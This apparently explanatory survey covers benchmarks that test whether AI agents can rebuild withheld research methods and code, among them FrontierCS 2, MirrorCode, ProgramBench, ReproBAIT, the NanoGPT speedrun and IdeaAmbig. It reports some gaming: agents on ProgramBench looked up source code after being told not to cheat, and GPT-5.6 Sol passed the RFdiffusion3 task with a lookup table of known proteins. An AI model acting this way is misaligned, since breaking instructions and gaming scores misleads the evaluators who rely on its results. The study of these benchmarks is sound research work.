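In October 2026, *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a harder form of masking, in which agents must improve on the code they replace. The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics. For 47 of them, the team took a published paper's code and deleted the part that implemented the paper's contribution; the other task is a code-breaking challenge. The agent works from the remaining code, without the paper or web access.

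One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for generating AI video faster. Video models spend most of their time on attention, a calculation of how each part of the video relates to the others. SVG-EAR sorts the parts into clusters, calculates attention exactly for the pairs of clusters where an estimate would be least accurate, and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the code that averages each cluster, chooses the pairs and calculates attention. They left the emptied functions in place, and the program still calls them, so the agent can see where its code has to fit.

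The agent has five hours and can edit only the files that held the deleted code. A private scoring system runs each version the agent submits on a set of development workloads, then returns a score and a count of the workloads that met each requirement. The agent never sees the original's score. It can submit up to 100 versions on about half the tasks, but only three on some slower tasks. At the end it picks one version, which the system runs on new workloads.

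That version passes only if it meets the requirement for every metric on every workload. For SVG-EAR, it must take no more than 96% of the original's time and stay within narrow margins of the original on three measures of image quality. Most runs that beat the original's combined score still failed because they fell short on at least one metric or workload.

Mang and colleagues ran 12 agents once on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half. With so few tasks, the standard error of that 58% pass rate is about seven percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 32 tasks that at least one agent passed, and all 12 agents failed the other 16.

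The case studies show that agents can pass with a different method. One task involves QuarterPIR, which lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. In the original, each reply includes a check value for every group of entries, although the user needs only one. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all these values with two checksums, a technique that disk arrays use to recover from two failed disks. This made the replies much smaller without giving the server any more information. Mang and colleagues could not see the new idea from the score and found it only by reading the code.

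Another task involves BBQ, a circuit that decides which waiting packet a network device should send next. The original reads counters from memory and must check each value against recent updates before using it. Gemini 4 Argon kept the memory but checked each value while it was still arriving. Claude Opus 5.5 moved every counter into registers, which are faster but take up more of the circuit. Both passed, as did GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5's circuit was the fastest and matched the original's function on the workloads tested, but it can't handle priority queues as large as those BBQ was designed for.

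An agent can therefore pass without recovering the original method. It can also fail after recovering it exactly, since an agent that restored SVG-EAR's code line for line would take 100% of the original's time, and the task requires 96%. GPT-6 Astra came closest on that task while keeping most of the original design. It measured the estimation error at intervals instead of predicting it, and made every clip faster. But its image quality fell short on two clips, so it failed, as did every other agent. The 58% pass rate could be higher or lower than the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the original method. Measuring that share would require comparing its code with the original on all 48 tasks.

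These results are strong if only a functional match matters. Memorisation is also less of a concern than usual. Models may have seen the original code in training, since it is public and some of it is many years old, but a model that remembered it perfectly would still have to improve on it.

The agents had advantages that an outsider would lack. They knew where the missing part belonged, had working code all around it, and could check their progress against requirements that the experimenters had set by measuring the original. Someone trying to reconstruct a secret method could measure the speed of their own version, but might not know how good the secret one was.

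### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Two tests from 2026 remove all the code but give the agent a working copy of the original program. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, built with the AI evaluator METR, agents recreate 25 command-line programs, including compression tools and interpreters for programming languages. An agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and can run the original with any input and see the output, but can't read its code or use the web. A task counts as solved only if the agent's program reproduces the original's output exactly on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers.

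Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which still counts as failure under the strict rule. Their one error concerns an obscure command for editing dates.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% across the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. If models have improved similarly on masking tests, the scores from 2025 are well out of date.

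The same model did far worse on a similar test. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, again with the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. No model fully solved any of the programs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

Differences between the tests probably explain most of this gap. ProgramBench includes some enormous programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg, and agents never see any of its tests. MirrorCode agents can check their work against the visible tests as often as they like. Agents also did far less work on ProgramBench than on the largest MirrorCode tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $3.81 and 93 model calls per ProgramBench program, although the limit was 1,000 steps, while one MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. A low score after $4 of work is weak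 evidence of what the model could do with a few hundred dollars.

All the programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode are open source, so memorisation could have helped on both. Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorisation wasn't the main reason they succeeded. Yang and colleagues required models to use a different programming language from the original's, which should make recalled code less useful. The two Claude Opus models did worse, but all three GPT models improved slightly.

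Keeping agents off the web was necessary. When Yang and colleagues gave four agents internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of judge models flagged cheating by the three stronger agents on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain.

An agent that can run the original program can discover details that nobody wrote down. Suppose the program discards readings above an undocumented cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1,000. The agent can try 500, see whether the program keeps it, and then try 250 or 750. Each run halves the range, so after 20 runs the agent knows the cut-off to within about a thousandth. If it had only a description that left out the number, it could make an educated guess but couldn't check it. Yang and colleagues argue that their tests are fair because an agent could discover any behaviour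 the tests check by running the same command on the original.

A program's behaviour reveals much less about how it works inside. Unlike the human programmers, the models in ProgramBench tended to put everything in one file with long functions, and the tests did not penalise them for it.

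## How much does success depend on how much is disclosed?

An outsider trying to reconstruct a withheld method often has only the description its owner chose to publish. A fuller description should help, but the size of the benefit has varied between experiments. When agents tried to rebuild a protein-design tool in 2026, those with the full paper scored about 8 points higher than those with only the abstract, on a scale where 100 means as good as the original. In a 2025 test on training a small language model, pseudocode for the missing change at least doubled the best agent's score.

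### Holding the task fixed

A controlled test of disclosure changes only the information the agent is given and keeps the task, agent, time limit and scoring rule the same. Kim and colleagues did this when they ran GPT-4o with and without a project's paper. RECLAIM's tiers don't provide this control because they contain different papers.

Suppose agents score 20 when given only the abstract and 90 when given the full paper. That gap would mean the paper contains details the agents need and can't supply themselves, so an owner who publishes only the abstract keeps a real advantage. If the agents score 85 and 90 instead, holding back the paper protects little, at least against those agents and on that measure.

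If scores stay flat as more is disclosed, the result is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes. The task may be so easy that every agent does well, or so hard that none does. The extra details may not affect the score, or the agents may be unable to use them. The agents may also already know the method from their training, but such knowledge would not help them reconstruct a method that nobody outside a company has seen.

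### An abstract against a full paper

The clearest example of this design is ReproBAIT, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues built at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of a tool's method, architecture and data. ReproBAIT measures how well agents can rebuild such tools from the published parts.

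Muthupandiyan and colleagues scored one function from each of three tools. ProteinMPNN takes a protein's three-dimensional backbone and proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into it. RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. The third tool, which they do not name for commercial reasons, designs small molecules. Its developers have described it in a paper but never released the code.

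| Tool | What the main score measures | Original tool's score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-source molecular design tool | Share of 100,000 requested molecules that are chemically valid | 97.5% |
| ProteinMPNN | Share of positions where the proposed sequence matches the natural protein | 50.9% |
| RFdiffusion3 | Share of 100 generated backbones that can fold as intended, according to other prediction programs | 95% |

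The agent received either the abstract or the entire paper with its supplementary material. In both conditions it also got training data, a detailed task description and 12 hours on one mid-range GPU. It could install software packages but had no other internet access. The agent could design its version however it liked and test it on the chosen measure, but a separate machine held the final test data. The team ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T three times in each condition, for 72 attempts in all, which cost about $21 each on average.

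They also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused. The results therefore describe the strongest models that attempted the task, and they don't account for refusal as an obstacle to reconstruction.

The team reports each result as reproduction fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{score of the agent's tool}}{\text{score of the original tool}}$$

This is a functional match on one measure, so an agent can exceed 100% by doing better on that measure, even if its tool is worse in other ways. The scale also has no common zero point. Random guessing would match about 5% of the positions in a protein, which gives a fidelity of about 10% for ProteinMPNN.

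Only ProteinMPNN allowed an informative comparison of the two conditions. The table shows the average of three attempts and the number of abstract-only attempts that a judge model flagged for signs that the agent was recalling the original.

| Agent | Abstract only | Full paper | Gain (points) | Abstract-only attempts with signs of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 8.5 | 3 of 3 |
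| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 8.4 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 4.9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 8.8 | 2 of 3 |
| Average | 84.5% | 92.2% | 7.7 | 7 of 12 |

A gain of 7.7 points in fidelity means that the agents' tools matched the natural protein at about 47 of every 100 positions instead of 43. This closed half of the average gap to the original tool. The gain is probably real, because all four agents improved. But repeated attempts by the same agent varied so much that the results are consistent with a gain of anywhere from about one to fourteen points.

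The choice of agent mattered more than how much of the paper it saw. Claude Opus 5 scored higher with only the abstract than the other three agents did with the full paper. The software around the model can matter even more. In a separate three-hour test on ProteinMPNN, switching to the coding tools Claude Code or Codex changed the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by at most 1.6 points, but Kimi K3's full-paper score fell from 71.9% to zero, probably because of problems with tool calls.

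The two conditions differed in prompt wording as well as in access to the full paper. The abstract-only prompt for ProteinMPNN tells the agent that a published study has already succeeded and that its job is to reproduce known results, while the full-paper prompt presents the job as building a model. This difference in wording probably had little effect, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the paper.

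For the closed-source tool, every agent averaged between 99.2% and 101.6% fidelity in both conditions. Average fidelity was about one point lower with the full paper, too small a difference to mean much when every agent could do the task almost perfectly.

### A perfect score from a lookup table

Judged by the main score alone, the abstract appears to have been enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce RFdiffusion3 almost perfectly. The model averaged 101.1% with the abstract and 99.6% with the full paper.

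GPT-5.6 Sol had submitted a lookup table of known proteins instead of training a tool that generates structures. Between 86% and 98% of its backbones were near-copies of entries in the Protein Data Bank, the public database of protein structures. The copies passed the test because real proteins fold. The team discovered this by comparing the output with the database, and counted all six attempts as failures to perform the task.

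Claude Opus 5 did train generators, and its best attempts reached 57.9% with the abstract and 60.0% with the paper. In each of those two attempts, at least 99 of the 100 backbones contained no beta sheet, one of the two common building blocks of protein structure, whereas 98 of 100 backbones from the original tool contained sheets. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suspect that structures without sheets pass the folding test more easily, so even 60% may overstate the model's success. Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts. The team concluded that no agent had clearly reproduced the tool.

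These results provide almost no evidence about how disclosure affects success. Claude Opus 5's three attempts with the full paper scored 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1%, so chance variation between runs was far larger than any plausible effect of having the paper.

The agents may also have had too little computing power. The team ran RFdiffusion3's own training code for 12 hours on the same kind of GPU, and the resulting model scored zero. They didn't adjust the code's settings for the shorter run, so a better-tuned version might have produced a useful model. But if the original code can't produce a working model in the time allowed, an agent's failure to do so is weak evidence that it misunderstood the paper.

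### Hints of different detail

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) compares more levels of disclosure than ReproBAIT, which has only two. Its tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. By May 2025, successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. The competition publishes the code for each record, so experimenters know which changes improved on the previous record and can hide them.

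The benchmark has 19 such improvements. For each, the agent starts with the code of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It gets no description of the change at hint level 0, pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) at level 1, a prose description at level 2, and a short paper at level 3. Some runs combine these hints. DeepSeek-R1 drafted all the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

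The score is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{old}}$ is the training time of the record the agent starts from, $t_{\text{new}}$ is the time of the next record, and $t_{\text{agent}}$ is the time of the agent's version. If the old record takes ten minutes, the new one takes eight, and the agent's version takes nine and a half, the agent has recovered 25% of the speedup. A version slower than the starting code gets a negative score.

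Zhao and colleagues tested four models, each with five methods of searching for a solution. The table gives the range of average scores across the five methods.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% or less | 20% or less | 20% or less | 20% or less |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
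| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38% | 20–28% | 12–24% | 9–30% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

o3-mini's success rose sharply when it was given pseudocode, but not when it was given the short paper, the hint most like a real publication. Pseudocode probably helped because it is close to the code the agent has to write, whereas with prose the agent has to work out how to turn an idea into changes to a particular program. An owner deciding what to publish may therefore need to consider the form of a description as well as its length.

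More information sometimes lowered scores. Adding the prose description and the short paper to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score with four of the five search methods. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, improved greatly with all three hints together, but it generally scored lower with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to make complicated changes and introduced bugs.

Even with all three hints, no agent recovered half of the speed-up on average. The hints described the exact change, so the main obstacle was probably turning that description into code that worked and ran fast.

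One record in the benchmark relied on FlexAttention, a software library released in August 2024, possibly too late for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to have learned about it in training. Zhao and colleagues added a blog post that explained the library with examples, but it did not improve either model's score. The scores fell by a small amount, from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1.

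Disclosing the starting code also helped. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier solutions instead of the human record, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. It recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human code. An outsider reconstructing a long chain of unpublished improvements would face the harder task of building on their own earlier solutions.

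### Newer agents on the speedrun

These models are well behind the agents in ReproBAIT, and newer agents have done much better on the speedrun when they could see other people's ideas. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. In their version of the competition, contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights) and related settings, and whoever reaches the target in the fewest training steps wins. Claude Code reached it in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

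Both agents could read human competitors' public submissions. One technique used in Claude Code's record, Contra-Muon, came from one of these submissions. Claude Code found that submission only after the researchers had restarted the agent. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

The apparently very steep response to disclosure may be partly due to the novelty rule, which is more restrictive than withholding a description. An agent that doesn't know a competitor's method can still use anything else in the published literature, but the novelty rule prohibited that. The experiment was also loosely controlled, with around 100 human interventions, and Prime Intellect calls the results "more of a lower bound" on what such agents can do.

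Intology, a company that builds AI research agents, found less progress in *NanoGPT-Bench*. Codex, Claude Code and a third agent recovered 9.3% of the progress humans had made, spending most of their computing time adjusting settings and seldom trying new algorithms. Neither this test nor Prime Intellect's gave agents graded hints, so they can't show whether pseudocode still helps more than prose.

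### A question and a method, but no paper

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a third kind of partial disclosure. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2024. The agent gets a research question, a high-level description of the method, and the project's code without the scripts for that experiment. It has to design the experiment, write and run the missing code, and draw a conclusion.

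The agent isn't given the paper. A language-model monitor searches the agent's logs for signs that the agent opened the paper, looked through earlier versions of the code or made up data.

The best scores on individual parts of a task ranged from about 21% for experiment design to 35% for code. The best agent got every part right, with code that ran, on only 0.5% of the tasks whose code the evaluators ran. The agents had at most 40 minutes per task and used models from early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

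Kon and colleagues did not run the same tasks with the paper available, so the scores don't show how much withholding it hurt performance, though the errors give some indication. The most common problem with the code (39.7%) was a missing essential component, such as a technique for making training more robust. The paper might well have prevented some of these omissions. It would have helped less with faulty software set-ups (29.4%) or errors in scripts and files (23.8%), which can occur however much is disclosed.

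Another 7.6% of errors were steps that agents added but the original design did not include. Some of these may have been reasonable ways to fill a gap. Kon and colleagues counted them as errors, so they graded agents partly on whether they matched the original method. Missing details therefore lower agents' scores more than they do in ReproBAIT.

### Easy targets

An easy target is enough to explain the flat result for ReproBAIT's closed-source tool. The original scores 97.5%, so even a perfect tool would have a fidelity of only 102.6%. The lowest of the 24 attempts reached 98.7%, which left almost no room for the full paper to help. Producing valid molecules is also only a minimum requirement for such a tool, and the test left out the parts of the original that search for molecules with useful properties. These limitations are unfortunate because this is the only one of the three tools whose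 code is really secret.

ProteinMPNN had no such ceiling, with attempts scoring from 52.9% to 112.5%. It may still have been easy because the agents knew exactly what inputs and outputs their tool should have, had suitable training data, and could measure their progress as often as they liked. They could have found some of the information withheld from them through trial and error.

METR (2026) suggests that agents may find good solutions to many "textbook" problems but be unable to improve highly optimised algorithms. The speedrun is closer to the second case, because its agents start with code that skilled people have already tuned, and most obvious improvements have been made. Zhao and colleagues found that agents generally recovered less from later records, which started from more heavily tuned code.

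This fits the idea that descriptions matter more when the target is hard to find by search, but the two cases differ in other ways. The speedrun agents were older and weaker, and the pseudocode described one specific change to existing code, while the ProteinMPNN paper described a whole tool. A proper test would run the same agents on both easy and hard targets.

### What the agents already knew

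If an agent remembers a published tool from its training, withholding the paper doesn't remove that information. ReproBAIT's abstract-only prompt for ProteinMPNN even named the paper, its lead author and the journal, which would make recall easier.

To check for memorisation, Muthupandiyan and colleagues used a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to search the record of each attempt for details of the original that the agent could not have found in the supplied material. The judge reported clear evidence of recall in 7 of the 72 attempts and suggestive evidence in another 17. ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools, accounted for 17 of these 24 attempts.

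On ProteinMPNN, 6.3% of Claude Opus 5's code exactly matched the original in stretches of at least 25 tokens (words or symbols) when the model had only the abstract, and 1.6% matched when it had the full paper. No other agent exceeded 2.7% on average. For RFdiffusion3, the overlap was never above 0.3%, and the closed-source tool had no public code to compare.

Claude Opus 5 had both the most overlap and the best abstract-only score, so recall may well have helped it. But recall doesn't seem to explain why disclosure had so little effect. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of recall in any abstract-only attempt on ProteinMPNN, and none of its code matched the original, yet it reached 82.1%. If Claude Opus 5 had been relying on memory instead of the paper, the paper should have helped it less than it helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but they gained almost the same amount, 8.5 and 8.4 points.

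This argument rests on three attempts per condition and on imperfect detectors. The judge model is weaker than the agents it assessed, and an agent can recall a design and express it in completely different code. The judge also flagged more attempts with the full paper (14 of 36) than with the abstract (10 of 36), which suggests it sometimes mistook details from the paper for memories. Muthupandiyan and colleagues describe the evidence of memorisation as moderate for ProteinMPNN and slight for the other tools, and can't say how much memorisation raised the scores.

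A model can also know a lot about a problem without remembering this particular solution. ProteinMPNN came out in 2022, and the prompts list several rival tools that the agents were not allowed to use. The models have probably read about many of these tools. This knowledge doesn't invalidate the result, because an outsider's agent could also use it to reconstruct a secret tool. Only memory of the target tool gives the agent an advantage it would lose if the tool had never been public.

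The speedrun shows that general knowledge may not be enough to recover a withheld method. In an analysis of the competition's 77 records up to March 2026, METR (2026) found that ideas taken directly from existing papers and software sped up training 6.7-fold, compared with 3.0-fold for adapted ideas and 1.6-fold for newly invented ones. Many of the hidden improvements were therefore in the literature, and the models may have seen the winning code in training. Without hints, the models still recovered no more than 20% of the speed-up. A model still has to pick a technique that suits the code from all those it has read about, and then make it work.

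RFdiffusion3 dates from September 2025, and few attempts on it showed signs of recall. But no agent clearly reproduced it, with or without the paper, so it did not help to separate memory from skill. A better test would use a tool that was released after the models' knowledge cutoff and that a strong agent can build in the time allowed.

### Details that make no difference

Some of the details in a paper may not affect the score. Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran ProteinMPNN's original training code under the agents' limits of 12 hours and one GPU, in effect adding a third information condition with the method fully disclosed. The code reached 89% of the published tool's performance, which is between the agents' averages with the abstract (84.5%) and with the full paper (92.2%). Claude Opus 5, given only the abstract, did better than the original code.

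Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that the full paper may not have helped more because the original researchers chose their settings for their own equipment and training time. An agent with less of both may do better with different settings, so copying the paper exactly could even hurt. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also scored the agents on performance and allowed any design, so a detail could matter a great deal for matching the original method but barely affect the score.

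A detail can also be important but useless to a particular agent. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with a single correct hint than with none. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), a test of agents on language-model research, giving the agent the true solution raised its scores on tasks such as designing a reward for training, but lowered them on tasks that involved constructing or filtering data. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the agent trying to copy the solution exactly without being a good enough programmer to do so.

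The effect of disclosure may therefore first grow and then shrink as agents improve. A weak agent can't turn a good description into working code, so it scores badly with or without one. A better agent can use the description but still needs it. A very strong one might work out most of the missing details or find substitutes. The older results on filling gaps in code fit the first part of this pattern, since in ResearchCodeBench access to the paper helped the strongest models most. ReproBAIT doesn't show the second part, because on ProteinMPNN the best and worst agents gained about the same amount from having the paper.

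ReproBAIT's agents also had a lot of help in the abstract-only condition. The task description specified the tool's inputs and outputs, and the agents received training data and software for checking their work. Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not test agents without the abstract, so the abstract itself may have contributed little. They suggest that controlling data deserves more study as a way to limit misuse, which makes sense if agents can do without much of the paper. But they did not vary access to the data, so we can't tell from their experiment how far the scores would fall without it.

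## Do models notice missing details and supply the right ones?

Language models seldom find the important gap in a method's description on their own, but they usually ask the right question once someone points it out. Much less evidence exists on whether they can work out the missing detail unaided. In two small tests that measured this directly, a strong model supplied the right detail in 14% and 30% of cases.

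### Noticing, asking and inferring

Suppose a paper reports that its researchers removed low-quality images but doesn't explain how they judged quality. Noticing the gap means recognising that nobody can repeat this step without a rule. Asking means requesting the missing details, such as the quality measure and the cut-off, or knowing which file to check for them. Inferring means naming the rule the researchers used without being told.

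Noticing a missing detail and supplying the right one are separate abilities. An agent that has seen a lot of similar code may write in the usual cut-off without noticing that the paper left it out, while another agent may see the gap but not know how to fill it.

Which ability matters most depends on the purpose. An agent checking published science can often write to the authors or look at their code, so it should ask, because an undisclosed guess could undermine the check. Someone reconstructing a secret method has nobody to ask and must infer the missing details. Scores for rebuilding whole papers don't separate these abilities, and PaperBench's addendum already supplied many of the missing details.

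### When nothing in the text decides

Some texts underdetermine the method they describe, meaning that two competent readers could fill a gap differently and nothing in the text shows which version is right.

Suppose two laboratories publish the same description, word for word. One of them discards images that score below 0.5 for quality and the other discards those below 0.8. A reader who has only the description must give the same answer for both laboratories, so the answer is wrong for at least one of them. The best a reader can do is to give the most common answer among all the authors who would have written that text:

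$$\text{highest possible accuracy} = \max_a P(a \mid \text{text})$$

Here $P(a \mid \text{text})$ is the share of those authors who made choice $a$. If 80% of them use 0.5, a reader who always answers 0.5 is right 80% of the time, and even a more skilled reader can't do better from the text.

Other evidence can raise this limit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, sort missing details by what an agent needs to recover them. Some become clear from the code of papers that the target paper cites. Others become clear only when the agent runs its own version and sees what happens, and some only from the habits of a whole field, which the agent has to learn from many similar projects. Borrowing a term from Harry Collins, who studied how scientists pass on skills, they call these details tacit knowledge and define them as

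$$\mathcal{K} = \{\phi : R_0 \nvdash \phi \ \text{ and } \ R_3 \vdash \phi\}$$

where $\phi$ is a decision needed to build the method, $R_0$ is the paper alone, $R_3$ is the paper plus all the other evidence, and $\vdash$ means that the agent can determine the decision correctly. The definition leaves out any decision that stays open even with all that evidence. An arbitrary choice that broke with convention and had no visible effect on the results would be one.

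### A benchmark of real gaps

In *IdeaAmbig*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around gaps in method descriptions. They count something as a gap if two competent people could follow the description and build materially different versions of the core method, with no evidence of which version was intended. They don't count ordinary settings such as batch size or learning rate unless the method depends on them.

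The benchmark has 163 real gaps, all from machine learning research. Of these, 121 come from discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where somebody asked how a published method worked and received an answer. The other 42 come from reports by researchers who tried to reproduce a paper. Ma and colleagues kept a gap only if the source also documented how to resolve it. They made another 497 gaps by taking complete descriptions and removing one important detail from each or making it vague.

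They tested 13 models on three tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol did best on all of them.

| Task | What the model receives | Best model, real gaps | Best model, inserted gaps | Human experts, real gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a description is ready to implement | A description with or without a gap | 67.5% | 86.4% | 91.0% |
| Find the gap and classify it | A description with one gap | 9.6% | 12.2% | 52.0% |
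| Seek the missing information | The description and a statement of the gap | 80.6% | 96.2% | 90.0% |

The first row shows F1 scores averaged over the two possible verdicts, so random answers would get about 50%. The human scores come from a sample of 50 real gaps. Two researchers answered each question and a third settled their disagreements, which probably raised the human scores.

None of the three tasks requires the model to state the missing detail. The 80.6% is a success rate for requesting information, so it doesn't show that the model could reconstruct that share of the missing details.

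### Finding the gap

A model succeeds on a known gap only if it describes the gap, chooses the right one of three broad types (ambiguity, incompleteness or inconsistency), and chooses the right one of ten narrower categories. The 9.6% is the average success rate across those ten categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Of all 163 gaps, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on only seven (4.3%).

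The model described the right gap in 16.0% of cases, whether or not it labelled the gap correctly. When Ma and colleagues repeated the test without asking for labels, this figure rose to 40.5%. The two figures are directly comparable, so having to classify the gap must have changed which gap the model reported. The experiment doesn't show why, but a list of categories may have led the model to look for a problem that fitted one of them.

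The 40.5% is probably the better measure of noticing, since people implementing a method don't have to label what is missing. But the model still missed about six in ten of the gaps that had held up real users, even though it had been told that each description contained one.

The model's wrong answers were nearly always specific. In the test with labels, 66.3% of its answers described an unrelated issue and 17.8% described one close to the real gap. Genuine problems that the benchmark failed to credit could explain some of these errors but not most, because reviewers found a second, equally serious gap in only 4.9% of the real descriptions, and then repaired, split or removed the faulty cases.

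Claude Opus 4.8 graded whether each answer matched the known gap. Its grades matched those of human graders 86% of the time, so grading errors could shift such low scores by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the tested model and the human experts.

More attempts barely helped. When GPT-5.6-Sol made five attempts at each description, at least one attempt named the right gap in 23.3% of cases. But when the model had to choose its best answer from the five, it was right 8.0% of the time, half as often as with a single attempt.

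A partial description of a secret method would probably have many gaps. Ma and colleagues tested a simpler case with multiple gaps. They wrote 50 descriptions, inserted two gaps in each, and let the model report as many gaps as it wanted. The model found at least one of the inserted gaps in 64% of the descriptions and both in 8%.

The judgements of readiness were unreliable in both directions. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted 31% of the descriptions that had a real gap and rejected 34% of those that didn't. It accepted, for example, a description of a graph attention network, which calculates how much weight to give each neighbour of a node in a graph. The description gave a formula for the raw scores and explained how to convert them into weights, but left out a step in between called LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative scores by 0.2 and so changes the weights.

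The model treated the calculation as complete. The method is well known, so the model had very likely seen the full formula in training, and it may have filled in the missing step from memory without noticing that the text lacked it. Or it may have missed the omission without supplying the step. A test of whether models notice omissions can't distinguish these explanations, although in the first case an agent could still write the correct program.

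### Why absent text is hard to spot

Models have trouble finding omissions even when they can see the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this task perfectly.

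The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes.

Models found added text much more easily than deleted text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%. One of them, GPT-4.1-mini, had scored 30.2% on finding deleted lines.

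Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one piece of text to another, because a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no text for attention to act on. Consistent with this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when a marker showed where each deletion had been. But the marker also makes the task easier by giving away the location, so this result doesn't prove that attention is responsible.

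These models are from 2025, and newer ones have probably improved. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave more recent models, including GPT-5.2, the same kind of task, but with damaged text. They put stray spaces inside words, as often happens when software extracts text from a PDF. On legal documents and mathematics problems, the three model families they studied most closely did worst with a moderate number of stray spaces and partly recovered when spaces separated nearly every letter. Agents often read papers as extracted text, so stray spaces could make omissions harder for them to find.

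Models also struggle with omissions in more practical tasks. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked judge models to check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note was paired with a correct version. Across eight judge designs, the judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omitted fact. Guessing would get 50%. In a separate study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not have the same weakness.

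Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several judgements didn't make the judges usefully better at detecting omissions. A checklist worked better, with the judge first listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one. Even so, the more sensitive of two checklist methods detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes.

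Both of these tests let the model compare a text with a fuller source. The reader of an incomplete paper has no such source and must know what a complete description would contain. The checklist might still help. An agent could list what every experiment of that type needs, such as rules for splitting the data and stopping the training, and then look for each item in the paper. This would help least with steps unique to the new method, because they wouldn't be on the list.

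### Asking for what is missing

Ma and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty lies in noticing the gap. They had GPT-5.6-Sol seek the missing information for the same 163 real gaps, with and without telling it what the gap was. To succeed, the model had to address the right gap, request enough information to close it, and avoid assuming an answer. It succeeded in 80.6% of cases when told the gap and 13.6% when it had to find the gap itself. It avoided unsupported assumptions about 96% of the time in both conditions, so without help it mostly asked about the wrong thing rather than assuming an answer.

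In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks called experts, and a gating network sends each piece of text through only a few of them. In one example, the paper compared such a layer with an ordinary one that had as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the mixture-of-experts layer's "activated parameters", but it didn't define that phrase. Every piece of text went through one shared expert and two others chosen by the gating network, so a reader might count all three experts, only the two chosen ones, or the gating network as well.

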